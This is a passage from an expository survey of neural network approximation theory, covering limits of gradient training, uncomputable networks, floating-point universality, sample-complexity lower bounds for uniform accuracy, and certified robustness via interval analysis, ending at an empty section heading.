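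A class of networks weakly approximates a target if its best hinge loss is below 1, the loss of the constant 0, by at least one over some polynomial in n. The general theorem applies to targets that ReLU networks with two hidden layers cannot weakly approximate, even with somewhat more than polynomial width. For such a target, gradient descent on a network of any depth, with polynomially many weights and steps and a standard random initialization, hardly reduces the loss. If it did, some derivative ∂g/∂θ would have to correlate noticeably with the target. That derivative is a Lipschitz function of x, so a network with two hidden layers could approximate it and would then weakly approximate the target.

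The theorem assumes a differentiable activation and exact gradients, averaged over the whole input distribution. Malach and colleagues cite a result by Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon that training on one random example at a time can imitate any polynomial-time learning algorithm, so a similar theorem about that method would need unproved assumptions from cryptography. They also acknowledge that the targets are hard to learn because they are so steep. Weak approximation also requires little accuracy. One hidden layer seems enough to weakly approximate Eldan and Shamir's radial function, for example, and Malach and colleagues leave open whether deeper networks can learn it accurately.

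Their second theorem covers statistical-query algorithms, which use averages over the data distribution, each with an error of up to τ, instead of individual examples. Such an algorithm can efficiently learn a class of targets slightly better than chance if and only if some kernel method with polynomially many features can weakly approximate the class.

Parity functions fail this test. The inputs are n numbers equal to 1 or −1, and the label is the product of an unknown subset of them. A ReLU network with one hidden layer of moderate width can represent any parity exactly. But any two different parities are uncorrelated, so for each query, at most 1/τ² parities give an answer that differs from a fixed default by more than τ. With n = 50 and τ = 0.001, one query can distinguish at most a million of the roughly 10^15 parities from the rest, so finding the right one takes about a billion queries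 in the worst case. Gaussian elimination can find the subset from little more than 50 noiseless examples, but it requires access to the individual examples.

### Training on functions that should be easy

The target functions of Malach and colleagues are extreme. Adcock and Dexter (2020), in *The gap between theory and practice in function approximation*, instead trained networks on functions that moderate-sized networks can approximate with high accuracy, according to approximation theorems. They used ReLU networks with up to 20 hidden layers of 800 neurons, and the optimiser Adam, a variant of gradient descent. Each training set gave the function's values, without noise, at up to about 1,000 random points in the cube (−1, 1)^d, and they repeated each experiment on 20 training sets. For comparison they used compressed sensing, which looks for a combination of a few polynomials that fits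 the same data.

They measured the L² error relative to the L² norm of the target:

| Target | Inputs | Best networks | Compressed sensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| exp(−(cos x₁ + … + cos x₈)/64) | 8 | About 3 correct digits | Nearly 8 correct digits |
| A less smooth function, more sensitive to some inputs than others | 8 | Error about 0.004 | Error about 0.02 |
| 1 if x₁ + … + x_d ≥ 0, otherwise 0 | 2 and 4 | At most 2 correct digits | No convergence |

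The first result is less impressive than it looks because this function varies only between about 0.88 and 0.93 on the cube. The best constant already has a relative error of about 0.006, so a network with an error of 0.001 is only six times better.

The stopping rule may explain part of this gap in single precision, where training stopped when the loss reached 5 × 10^(−7). The loss is a mean squared error, so the typical error at a training point was still about 0.0007. But the rule cannot explain the gap in double precision, where the tolerance was 5 × 10^(−16), which corresponds to a typical error of 2 × 10^(−8). Adcock and Dexter report that even these runs usually could not get beyond four digits.

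Some networks fitted the training points but were inaccurate between them. One with 20 layers of 200 neurons, trained on a function of one variable to a tolerance of 5 × 10^(−7), had a sharp spike near x = 0.2334. With 800 neurons per layer, spikes appeared throughout the interval. A single narrow spike can leave the L² error small even when it makes the sup-norm error large.

The size of the weights may partly explain the result for the discontinuous target. A ReLU network with five nonzero weights can bring the L² error below 0.001, but one of those weights has to be about a million. Training starts from weights near zero and takes ever smaller steps, so it may never reach a weight that large. In the experiments, the weights stayed much smaller.

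Adcock and Dexter also prove what they call a practical existence theorem, which promises a training procedure as well as a network. The hidden layers have fixed weights that make them compute polynomials, and training adjusts only the output weights, with a penalty on their size. For analytic targets, every minimiser of this loss has a sup-norm error of at most

C exp(−γ s^(1/d)), where s is about √m up to logarithmic factors

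and m is the number of training points. Because only the output weights vary, the loss is convex and has no local minima in which training could get stuck. But the procedure is compressed sensing written as a network, so it performs no better, and Adcock and Dexter do not claim that it is practical.

In the first experiment, compressed sensing reached nearly eight digits of accuracy from the same kind of data, so the points contained enough information for someone who knew the target was smooth. Standard training did not find a network that used that information. For the second and third targets, not assuming smoothness was an advantage. The experiments cover only fully connected ReLU networks with a squared loss, and Adcock and Dexter expect some other setups to do better. *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning* (2021) later proved that such a gap exists, using lower bounds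 on the number of samples.

### Networks that no algorithm can compute

In all these cases, a search could still succeed given enough time. *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?* (Colbrook, Antun and Hansen, 2021; journal version 2022) describes problems for which good networks exist but no algorithm can compute them to the required accuracy.

Their problems come from imaging. The aim is to recover x from measurements y = Ax, where the matrix A has fewer rows than columns, which means that many x fit the same measurements. A standard method chooses the x that minimises the sum of the absolute values of its entries, or a similar expression. The network should take y and return this minimiser. The training algorithm receives approximations to A and to sample measurements, correct to as many digits as it needs.

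A case with one measurement shows what can go wrong. Suppose we minimise |x₁| + |x₂| subject to y = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂, where a₁ and a₂ are close to 1. The minimiser is (y/a₁, 0) if a₁ is larger and (0, y/a₂) if a₂ is larger. If they are equal, every point on the segment between these two is a minimiser. For any given a₁ and a₂, some minimiser is a linear function of y, so a tiny network computes it exactly.

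Suppose y = 0.01 and every approximation the algorithm receives for a₁ and a₂ is exactly 1. If ties are possible, it must output a network after reading finitely many digits. Those digits are also consistent with a₁ being slightly larger than a₂, or slightly smaller. The right answers in those two cases are close to (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01), which are 0.014 apart, so the network is wrong by at least about 0.007 in one of them. No algorithm can therefore guarantee an error below 0.001. An algorithm can guarantee an error below 0.01 without reading any digits, because (y/2, y/2) is always close enough. If we rule out ties, an algorithm can wait until it sees which coefficient is larger, but there is no limit on how many digits that may take.

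The theorem combines these three behaviours in a single class of problems. For every K of at least 3 and every L, there is a class, well-conditioned by the usual measures, such that:

- No algorithm can compute networks with K correct digits for the whole class, and no randomised algorithm can do so with probability above 1/2.
- Some algorithm achieves K − 1 digits, but every such algorithm may need arbitrarily many training data.
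- Some algorithm achieves K − 2 digits with only L training data.

Here, "more training data" includes more accurate approximations to the same matrix and measurements. According to *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?*, the barrier remains even for a machine that can solve the halting problem, which no ordinary computer can. Extra computing power doesn't help in the small example because the algorithm may not have read the decisive digit.

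Colbrook's *Stable and Accurate Neural Networks* reports a numerical test with a 19 × 20 matrix and 8,000 training samples. In a class designed to rule out an accuracy of 10^(−3), two kinds of network had errors of 0.0030 and 0.0026. These errors did not change when the inputs' accuracy rose from 10 binary digits to 30.

The barrier disappears if A satisfies a condition from compressed sensing that prevents two different sparse vectors (vectors with few nonzero entries) from producing nearly the same measurements. The small example violates this condition because (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01) give the same y when a₁ = a₂. Under the condition, Colbrook and colleagues give an algorithm that computes stable networks whose error falls exponentially with the number of layers, down to a level set by the noise and by how far x is from sparse. They prove that suitable random sampling patterns for image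 reconstruction satisfy the condition with high probability. The theorem therefore shows that the existence of a good network is not enough for learned image reconstruction to succeed, but not that reconstruction must fail.

Similar results hold for other training problems. *Computability of Optimizers* (2023) proves that no algorithm can compute the loss-minimising weights of a certain shallow network, though other weights might give nearly the same function. *Limitations of Deep Learning for Inverse Problems on Digital Hardware* (2022) notes that a reliable training algorithm can exist only if the map from measurements to images is computable. *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) shows that training ReLU networks with a fixed architecture produces either inaccurate or unstable networks on many simple classification problems for which accurate and stable networks exist.

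### Starting from a description of the target

Computing a network is much easier if we have a program for the target function instead of data. For a function of one variable with a known bound on its slope, we can evaluate the program at the staircase's thresholds and write down the weights.

Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2025), in *A Universal Uniform Approximation Theorem for Neural Networks*, prove that a single ReLU network with fixed weights can approximate every continuous function from [0,1]^d to itself. The network has d + 2 inputs: the point x, a number that encodes the target f, and the tolerance ε. Feeding its output back in as input T times gives f(x) to within ε, with the same T for every x. The digits of the encoding list increasingly accurate piecewise linear approximations to f, and a program can produce these digits if and only if f is computable.

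T is also closely related to how hard f is to compute. If an ordinary computer can approximate f in polynomial time, T is polynomial too. The hardest part of the proof is handling the input, because the network has to turn a real number into digits, and no continuous function can do this correctly at every point.

The compilation theorem of Kratsios and colleagues also needs no training, but the resulting network can require as much computation as the algorithm it copies. For example, the standard dynamic programming method for finding the shortest tour through k towns takes on the order of k² × 2^k operations, or about 400 million for 20 towns.

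### Rounded arithmetic

Computers usually store real numbers in floating point, as a fixed number of significant binary digits times a power of two. This format can represent only finitely many numbers, including a largest one, so the computer rounds the results of operations. Many universality proofs use huge weights or differences between nearly equal numbers, and rounding can cause large errors in both.

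The softplus network that approximates x² is an example. With h = 0.001, its error on [−1,1] is below 10^(−7) in exact arithmetic. But its output weights are so large that it adds terms in the millions, where neighbouring single-precision numbers are at least 0.25 apart. Its output is therefore a multiple of 0.25, and where x² = 0.125 the error is at least 0.125. The version with h = 0.1 is less accurate in exact arithmetic but much more accurate in single precision. In the 16-bit format float16, whose largest number is 65,504, the output weights for h = 0.001 would overflow to infinity.

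Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, prove a universality theorem for networks that compute entirely in floating point. For ReLU, sigmoid and most other activations in use, and for any function on [−1,1]^d with its values rounded to floating-point numbers, some network equals the rounded function exactly at every floating-point input in the cube. Its error over these inputs is therefore zero in both the L^p and the sup norm. The function can be discontinuous because the network has to match it at only finitely many inputs.

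The theorem holds even when the activation leaves its input unchanged. In exact arithmetic such a network is affine, but rounding is nonlinear. For example, adding 2^23 to a single-precision number x between 0 and 1 and then subtracting 2^23 acts as a threshold unit. The result is 0 for x up to 1/2 and 1 for larger x, because the only single-precision numbers between 2^23 and 2^24 are whole numbers.

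Hwang and colleagues also prove that interval analysis can be exact for these networks. This method takes a range for each input and calculates a range for the result of every operation, to certify that small changes to the input cannot change the output much. The calculated ranges are usually too wide, as when x lies in [0,1] and the method gives [−1,1] for x − x, which is always 0. The theorem provides a network for which the method finds the exact smallest and largest output over every box of inputs. So if an accurate and robust classifier exists, some floating-point network makes the same predictions, and interval analysis can certify that network's robustness. Hwang and colleagues report that the best provably robust networks are less than 63% accurate on the image benchmark CIFAR-10, while ordinary ones exceed 99%. Their theorem rules out limited expressive power as the cause of this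 gap.

The exact match depends on the order of the additions, because (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can round differently. The theorem assumes that each neuron adds its terms from left to right, so hardware that adds them in another order may compute a different function.

The hardest targets also still require enormous networks. Single precision has about 2.1 billion numbers between −1 and 1, and an arbitrary target can take any 32-bit value at each of them. A network with 32-bit weights therefore needs roughly 2 billion weights to cover every target of one input, and more than 10^18 for two inputs. The fixed-size network of Maiorov and Pinkus has no counterpart here because it relies on weights that each store unlimited information.

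## How many samples accuracy everywhere requires, 2020 to 2026

Even with unlimited computing power, training that always finds the best answer its data allow can still fail, because the data may not determine the target. A moderate number of samples is enough to learn a moderate-sized network with small average error. Keeping the largest error over all inputs small can require a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of input variables, even if every sample is exact and the target is itself a small ReLU network.

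### A spike in eight dimensions

Cut the cube [0,1]^8 into 10^8 cells of side 0.1, and let c be the centre of one cell. For each coordinate, two neurons give

Λ_i(x) = 20σ(x_i − c_i + 0.05) − 40σ(x_i − c_i).

This is the one-dimensional tent without its third neuron, so it keeps falling to the right of the cell instead of staying at zero. One more neuron combines the eight coordinates into a spike:

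T(x) = σ(Λ_1(x) + … + Λ_8(x) − 7).

At c every Λ_i equals 1, so T(c) = 1. Outside the cell, at least one Λ_i is zero or negative and none exceeds 1, so their sum is at most 7 and T is zero. The network has 8 × 2 + 1 = 17 neurons and at most 50 nonzero weights and biases.

Suppose a method samples the target at a million points, however chosen. At least 99% of the cells contain none of these points. If the target is T or −T in one of the empty cells, all million values are zero, so the method returns the same answer g for both targets. At c, T is 1 and −T is −1, so g is wrong by at least 1 for one of them. More computing time cannot help, because the data are the same for both targets.

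Choosing each point based on earlier values doesn't help either, because as long as every value is zero, the method samples the same points as it would if the target were zero everywhere. Choosing points at random also doesn't help. If we pick the spike's cell and sign at random, the method misses the spike with probability at least 0.99, so for some target its expected largest error is at least 0.99.

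The same problem is trivial when the error is averaged over the cube. The L^1 norm of T is about 3 × 10^(−14) and its L^2 norm is about 7 × 10^(−8), so a method that always returns zero has almost no error in either norm.

The target is also easy to describe, since 28 bits specify the cell and the sign. Sampling is a very inefficient way to obtain those bits, because a value of zero rules out only one of the 10^8 cells.

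### The bound for networks of limited size

Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, turned this argument into a theorem with explicit constants. Suppose the target can be any ReLU network with d inputs, L layers including the output layer (L at least 3), width up to 3d, and weights and biases between −c and c. Then a method that guarantees a largest error of at most ε needs at least

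(c^L × (3d)^(L−1) / (1536dε))^d samples.

For d = 15, c = 2, L = 7 and ε = 1/1024, this is about 10^160. The theorem covers adaptive and randomised methods and does not rely on unproved assumptions such as P ≠ NP.

Depth matters because the limit on the weights also limits how steep a spike can be. Each extra layer can sum 3d copies of the spike, each with weight c, which makes it 3dc times taller (90 times in the example) without making it wider. Narrower networks are somewhat easier to learn. If the width is B, the proof uses spikes that depend on at most B/3 of the coordinates, so the exponent drops from d to B/3, rounded down, when that is smaller than d.

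Berner and colleagues also prove an upper bound. Limiting the weights limits the network's Lipschitz constant, so a method can sample the function on a grid and use the nearest sampled value everywhere else. The number of samples this takes grows like ε^(−d), as in the lower bound, but with a much larger constant. With eight inputs and the squared weights in each layer summing to at most 1, the upper bound is about 10^34 times the lower one. They conjecture that both bounds can be improved.

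In the L^p norm, the lower bound on the error with m samples is of order m^(−1/p − 1/d). The extra factor m^(−1/p) appears because the spike has a volume of about 1/m. For p = 2, this bound does not make learning intractable, which is consistent with the average-error rates in generalisation theory. Berner and colleagues note that the known L^p guarantees get worse as p grows.

To test whether ordinary training has the same difficulty, they drew the weights of 40 "teacher" networks at random, with one or three inputs, and trained "student" networks on the teachers' values at 100 to 100,000 random points. Across 8,640 runs, the worst-case error over the teachers was clearly larger in the sup norm than in L^1 or L^2. With one input, the sup-norm error seemed to stop improving as the number of samples increased. In one case with 100 samples, the largest error was 0.0027, compared with an L^1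 error of 0.00024, because the teacher had spikes between the sample points.

In a separate example, a network trained on 1,000 samples of the target log(sin(50x) + 2) + sin(5x) had an L^1 error of 0.0028 and a largest error of 0.19. These experiments show that narrow errors occur even when no adversary places them. They do not test the exponential growth in required samples as dimension increases, because three input dimensions are too few.

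### The theory-to-practice gap

Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021) had earlier studied how fast the error can fall as the number of samples grows, in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning via Sampling Complexity bounds*. The term "theory-to-practice gap" comes from Adcock and Dexter, whose trained networks were less accurate than approximation theory allows. Grohs and Voigtlaender consider target functions that networks approximate easily, meaning that for every n, some ReLU network with at most n nonzero weights is within n^(−α) of the target everywhere. The larger α is, the faster this error bound falls as n grows.

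Suppose the weights lie between −1 and 1 and the networks have at most ℓ layers, with ℓ at least 3. Let k be ℓ/2, rounded down. With N samples, the best possible guarantee on the largest error falls like N^(−β), where

β = (1/d) × α/(α + k).

However large α is, β stays below 1/d. If the depth can grow without limit, no positive β is possible. For the L^2 error, the best exponent provably lies between α/(2α + 2) and 1/2 + α/(α + k).

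Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner (2025), in *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators*, lowered the upper limit. For the L^p norm it is now

1/p + (1/d) × α/(α + k).

Their proof uses a single spike in a random position. With probability at least 1/2, every sample differs from the spike's centre by more than r = N^(−1/d)/4 in some coordinate, so a spike of half-width r is zero at every sample. Its height h is limited because the spike has to belong to the class. With n weights of size at most 1, a network can reach a slope of order n^k, so it takes about (h/r)^(1/k) weights to build the spike. Smaller networks do little better than the zero function, which has error h, so h can be at most about n^(−α) for this n. Solving for h gives r^(α/(α+k)), which is the source of the second term of the exponent, and the first term comes from the spike's volume, about 1/N.

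For d = 8, α = 10 and ℓ = 3, the exponents are as follows:

| What grows | Error | Exponent | Growth needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of the best network | Largest | 10 | 1.07 times |
| Samples | Largest | 0.114 | 446 times |
| Samples | L^2 | 0.455 to 0.614 | 3.1 to 4.6 times |

The L^2 row is much better than the sup-norm row, and its lower end does not depend on d. But it shows only that a method exists, and that method may take an impractical amount of computing.

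Polynomials have no such gap. A polynomial of degree n in d variables has about n^d coefficients, and Grohs and Voigtlaender note that for classical smoothness classes, about that many samples are enough to reach the accuracy such polynomials allow. Networks differ because one with 50 parameters, unlike a low-degree polynomial, can be zero on almost the whole cube and still have a spike somewhere.

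Grohs and Voigtlaender show that even when estimating only a single number, the target's average over the cube, no method's error can fall faster than N^(−2) in the number of samples N, or faster than N^(−1) if the depth is unlimited. Averaging the values at random points already achieves N^(−1/2).

### Inputs that are functions

A neural operator is a network whose input is a function. DeepONet, one common design, reduces this function to a finite list of numbers, such as weighted averages, and passes the list to a feedforward network. The Fourier neural operator uses the function's low-frequency Fourier components to combine values from different parts of it.

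Grohs and colleagues extend the gap result to both designs. However quickly the approximation error falls with the number of parameters, the L^p error cannot fall faster than N^(−1/p), where N is the number of samples. The largest error over a compact, convex, infinite-dimensional set of inputs may still go to zero, but only more slowly than N^(−a) for every a > 0. If it fell like 1/log N, for example, halving it would mean squaring the number of samples.

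The proof reduces the problem to finitely many inputs. For any d, the class contains operators that depend on only d features of the input function, so the bound 1/p + 1/d applies. Because d can be arbitrarily large, the 1/d term goes to zero. For the sup norm, p can also grow without limit, so 1/p goes to zero too. Universality on compact sets of functions is therefore compatible with extremely slow learning.

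With noisy samples and less restricted targets, even the average error can fall this slowly. In *Towards Sharp Minimax Risk Bounds for Operator Learning*, Adcock, Maier and Parhi (2025) measure error under a probability distribution over inputs. They prove that the best worst-case error for general Lipschitz operators cannot fall like any power of the sample size, even if the operators have any finite degree of smoothness. This limit does not apply to holomorphic operators, which have convergent power series. *A short tour of operator learning theory* (2026) reviews error bounds for holomorphic operators that assume an exact minimiser of the training loss.

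### Smoother targets and smaller weights

Real targets may be less jagged than the spike, but limiting their slope alone does not help much. If the slope in each coordinate is at most 1, the eight-dimensional spike can still have height 0.05, so a million samples cannot guarantee an error below 0.05. Bounding higher derivatives helps more. When all derivatives up to order s are bounded, the best uniform error is of order N^(−s/d). Ignoring constants, which can be very large, reaching an error of 0.01 with d = 8 takes about 10^16 samples for s = 1 and about 100 for s = 8.

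So this objection holds when the target is very smooth and the method uses that smoothness. Berner and colleagues accept this, and give the example of fitting a polynomial and then converting it into a network. Knowing only that some small ReLU network fits the target is not enough for the objection to hold.

Algebraic structure, like smoothness, can reduce the number of samples needed. *Tight L∞ Sample Complexity for Low-Degree and Sparse Boolean Polynomials* (van Doornmalen, Molina and colleagues, 2026) studies functions of n two-valued inputs. The goal is to optimise the learned function, which requires accuracy everywhere because a single large error could produce a false optimum. For bounded polynomials of degree d, the number of noisy samples needed grows like n^(d+1). For polynomials with s terms, where s is at most n, it grows like ns². With n = 50 and d = 2, the degree-based rate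 gives 125,000 samples, ignoring constants, compared with about 10^15 possible inputs.

If the two values are 1 and −1, a spike at one of those inputs is a product of n factors, such as (1 + x_1)/2 × (1 − x_2)/2 × …. It has degree n and 2^n terms, so neither class contains it. The lower bounds in this setting also hold for adaptive methods.

Penalising large weights is a weaker remedy. If d = 8 and the squared weights in each layer add up to at most 1, the lower bound of Berner and colleagues exceeds a single sample only for ε below about 0.00016, so it does not rule out moderate accuracy with few samples. But at ε = 10^(−5) the bound is about 5 billion samples. The penalty lowers the spikes but leaves the exponent unchanged, and the networks that remain are too flat to represent many targets. Grohs and Voigtlaender likewise find that weight decay, the usual penalty on squared weights, does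 not remove the gap.

### Other kinds of data and other activations

Measuring derivatives as well as values does not help, because every derivative of the spike is zero outside its cell.

If the target is a single spike, measuring its integral over half of the cells, instead of sampling it at points, shows whether the spike is in that half. Halving the remaining cells this way 27 times finds the right one among 10^8, provided the measurements can detect an integral of 3 × 10^(−14). Grohs and colleagues leave open whether their bounds hold for such nonlocal data. They expect the bounds to hold in general, but think that combining nonlocal data with a smaller class of targets could improve the rates.

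The theorems also describe the worst target for each method. Bad targets are common within the family of spikes, since a method with a million samples fails on a random spike at least 99% of the time. But nobody has shown that targets in applications resemble these spikes, and Berner and colleagues leave open how typical the failure is among networks.

The proofs also don't cover every activation function. The spike has to be exactly zero at the sampled points, which is easy for a ReLU network. A tanh network is analytic, so it cannot be zero on part of the cube unless it is zero everywhere. Its values far from the spike could therefore reveal that the spike exists in exact arithmetic, but they may not on a computer. In double precision, tanh(t) rounds to −1 for t below about −19, so (1 + tanh(t))/2 becomes exactly zero. *Limitations of Learning Tanh Neural Networks with Finite Precision*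 (2026) studies how many function values the best possible algorithm needs in this case. In 2025 Grohs and colleagues knew of no such gap for smooth activations, although the Fourier neural operator usually uses a smooth activation.

### Adversarial training with a correction

*Sup-Norm Convergence of Deep Neural Network Estimator for Nonparametric Regression* (Imaizumi, 2023) proves that a network trained on noisy data with a modified form of adversarial training can converge to a smooth target in sup norm.

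Ordinary adversarial training penalises the network f for its worst error near each training input X_i, by minimising the average of

max (Y_i − f(x′))² over all x′ within distance h of X_i.

This loss compares f(x′) with the label of X_i, so minimising it can favour the wrong function, even though it seems suited to the sup norm. Suppose the target zigzags between 0 and 1 with period 0.1, and h = 0.1. Every neighbourhood then contains points where the target is 0 and others where it is 1. With noiseless labels and uniformly distributed inputs, the true function has an average loss of 7/12, while the constant 1/2 has an average loss of 1/12, and more data cannot correct this. Imaizumi proves that for some targets, noise and h, the error stays above a fixed positive number with probability at least 1/2, for every sample size of at least three.

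The correction replaces Y_i with a preliminary estimate of the target at x′, such as the average label of the training inputs nearest x′. A large network error at some point then raises the loss at every training input within h of that point. Even at a corner of the cube, these inputs make up a fraction of at least order h^d of the sample, so if the average loss is small, the largest error is small too.

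The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The inputs have a density above some positive constant on the whole cube.
- The target has smoothness β, which for β = 1 means a bounded slope.
- The preliminary estimate already converges to the target in the sup norm at the best possible rate, up to logarithms.

With n samples, the network's expected squared sup-norm error is then of order n^(−2β/(2β+d)), up to logarithmic factors, and no method can achieve a better rate. If the target is only continuous, the error still goes to zero, provided the preliminary estimate converges. Both results assume that training finds the exact minimum of the loss.

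This is consistent with the lower bounds, because the rate is still subject to the curse of dimensionality. For β = 1 and d = 8, halving the error takes about 1,024 times as much data. The constants are also large. The bound contains the factor h^(−d), which is about 17 million when h = 1/8 and d = 8, and the term for the preliminary estimate contains this factor twice.

The third assumption limits the theorem's contribution. For β up to 1, the nearest-neighbour average already achieves the optimal rate, so adversarial training transfers that guarantee to a network without improving it. This is still useful if the application requires a network, because networks trained by least squares had no comparable guarantee.

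In Imaizumi's simulations, with one, two and seven inputs and 400 to 1,600 samples, the corrected method's largest error fell steadily in nearly all cases. Least squares improved more slowly or not at all, and ordinary adversarial training sometimes did as well as the corrected version. The simulations did not test the nearest-neighbour estimate on its own. They also measured the largest error at 10,000 random points, equivalent in seven dimensions to a grid with fewer than four points per axis, so they could easily have missed a narrow spike.

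## Tasks in which the choice of norm decides the outcome

The cost of a utility's errors in forecasting tomorrow's electricity demand depends mostly on their average size. If tomorrow's inputs follow the same distribution as the training data, a small L^p error under that distribution is enough, and a narrow spike in the error adds almost nothing to the cost, but the same network can become useless if the input distribution changes.

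### When the input distribution changes

Suppose the inputs have distribution μ in training and ν in use, and the density of ν is at most M times that of μ everywhere. Then the average of |e|^p under ν is at most M times its average under μ, so

L^p(ν) norm of e ≤ M^(1/p) × L^p(μ) norm of e.

For M = 10,000 and p = 2, the error can grow by a factor of 100. Suppose a network predicts braking distances, and one training example in 10,000 comes from an icy road. If the network is wrong by 1 on ice and exact elsewhere, its L^2 error is 0.01 in training but 1 in a place where every road is icy.

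The training error gives more warning when p is larger. The same network already has an L^10 error of 0.4 in training, and the factor M^(1/p) is only 2.5 for p = 10. A sup-norm bound needs no factor, provided that the new inputs stay inside the set where the bound holds.

M can be very large when there are many inputs. For example, if there are 50 independent inputs and the density of each at most doubles, M can reach 2^50, and the L^2 error can grow by a factor of 2^25, about 34 million.

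Often there is no finite M. If the new inputs fall in a region that had probability zero in training, the training error gives no information about the error there. Even a small shift in the mean of a Gaussian distribution rules out a finite M. When the mean of a standard normal input moves from 0 to 1, the ratio of the new density to the old is e^(x − 1/2), which grows without limit as x increases. Controlling the training error in a higher norm still helps in this case, because large ratios are rare. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the new L^2 error is at most e^(1/4), about 1.28, times the old L^4 error.

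### Errors close to ordinary inputs

An attacker can choose the input instead of drawing it at random. Work on image classification usually assumes that the attacker can change every pixel value by at most a fixed amount, such as 8/255 of the full brightness range. Cybenko's classification theorem bounds only the volume of the misclassified set, and in high dimensions a set of tiny volume can lie close to most inputs.

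A CIFAR-10 image is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. If we draw these numbers uniformly at random, their sum has mean 1,536 and standard deviation 16. Suppose a classifier is wrong exactly when the sum exceeds 1,616, five standard deviations above the mean. It then misclassifies about one image in 3.5 million. But raising every number by 8/255, capping each at 1, increases the sum by about 95. The classifier misclassifies about 82% of images changed this way.

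This calculation shows only that a classifier's average error can be tiny even when most inputs are next to one it gets wrong. It doesn't show how real classifiers fail, because it uses uniformly random images, which look like static.

A small enough sup-norm error rules this out, as it did for classes separated by a gap. If the target has the right sign and an absolute value of at least m throughout the box of allowed changes around an image, any network that differs from the target by less than m everywhere in the box classifies the whole box correctly. But we still have to check the whole box for a trained network, because testing sample points can miss a spike between them.

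### Networks that interval analysis can certify

Interval analysis can check a whole box at once, but the ranges it finds depend on how the network computes its function. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, illustrate this with a ramp that equals 1 for x ≤ 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1 and stays there. Two ReLU formulas for the ramp are

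σ(1 − σ(x)) and 1 − σ(x) + σ(x − 1).

For x in [0,2], interval analysis of the first formula gives the exact range [0,1]. For the second, it gives 1 − [0,2] + [0,1] = [−1,2], because it treats the two neurons as if they varied independently. Classical approximation theorems do not distinguish between these networks, since both compute the same function.

Baader and colleagues proved that for every continuous function f on a compact set and every δ > 0, there is a ReLU network for which interval analysis gives the minimum and maximum of f on every box in the set to within δ. When the box is a single point, this is uniform approximation.

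Their construction cuts the range of f into thin horizontal slices. If f runs from 0 to 1 and δ = 0.1, there are 20 slices of height 0.05, and f is the sum of 20 functions, each measuring how much of one slice lies below the graph. On a box where f varies between 0.3 and 0.6, interval analysis shows exactly that the slices well below 0.3 are full and those well above 0.6 are empty. Only two slices near 0.3 and two near 0.6 can contribute errors, each of at most 0.05.

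In *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020) extended the theorem to sigmoid, tanh, softplus and many other activations. They also deduced that if a continuous classifier is robust on a finite set of images and never exactly undecided near them, there is a network that agrees with it on those images and that interval analysis can prove robust. Choosing δ smaller than the classifier's margin m is enough.

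The proofs are constructive, but the resulting networks are huge. They may need a separate bump for every box whose corners lie on a grid. Dividing each axis into ten steps gives 55 intervals with endpoints on the grid, so ten inputs give 55^10 boxes, about 2.5 × 10^17.

Wang and colleagues also proved that no efficient general method can build such networks unless P = NP. Consider a network on the cube [0,1]^d with outputs between 0 and 1. Estimating its minimum and maximum to within 1/2 is trivial, because 1/2 is always an acceptable answer for both. For any smaller tolerance the problem is NP-hard, because a network can evaluate a logical formula so that its maximum is high if some assignment makes the formula true and low otherwise. If we could quickly convert any network into one with precise interval bounds, a single pass of interval analysis would solve this problem. The conversion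 is therefore hard in general, even when the original network is accurate and robust.

One hidden layer is enough for uniform approximation but not for interval approximation. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, consider the points 2, 4, 6, … on a line, labelled alternately −1 and 1. Some ReLU network with one hidden layer correctly classifies every input within distance 1/2 of these points, but with nine or more points, interval analysis cannot prove that any such network does so. The network's output must change direction repeatedly as the input increases, and each change requires a neuron. At one end of the line, many neurons with opposing effects are active at once, and interval analysis adds up their ranges as if the effects could not cancel.

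Mirman and colleagues prove that interval analysis fails on three points on a line for every ReLU network, however deep, if the boxes may come arbitrarily close to the boundary between classes. This is consistent with the approximation theorem, which allows an error of δ and therefore needs some margin. Exact interval bounds are harder to obtain than approximate ones. According to *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023), ReLU networks can achieve them for every monotone piecewise linear function of one variable but not for every convex one. Hwang and colleagues obtained exact bounds for all targets in floating-point arithmetic, where there are only finitely many inputs.

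### What certified training achieves

Certified training looks for networks that a verifier can prove robust. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, start with a teacher network trained on attacked images. They then train a student of the same architecture to reproduce the teacher's answers on attacked images, and at the same time to reduce an upper bound on its worst-case loss that comes from interval analysis. These are their results on CIFAR-10:

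| Radius | Network | Accuracy | Correct under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | About 0% |
| 2/255 | Student | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| 8/255 | Teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | About 0% |
| 8/255 | Student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The last column gives the share of test images for which a verifier proves the answer correct on the whole box. The verifier is more precise than interval analysis alone, but it could not certify the teacher on any of the first ten images within its 1,000-second limit. The teacher may still be robust on many images.

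Certification lowers the student's accuracy by about 9 points at the smaller radius and 20 at the larger one. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026), which uses a similar method, also reports that verifiability "still comes at a significant cost in standard performance".

Progress at the larger radius has been slow. In 2019, Baader and colleagues cited 32.04% as the best certified accuracy at that radius. Melis and colleagues list 35.84% as the best for ReLU networks and 40.39% for a special architecture with Lipschitz constant 1. Like the floating-point theorem, the interval theorems rule out limited expressive power as the cause of the gap between teacher and student. They do not show whether a suitable network could be small enough to use, or whether training could produce it.

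### Certificates of stability

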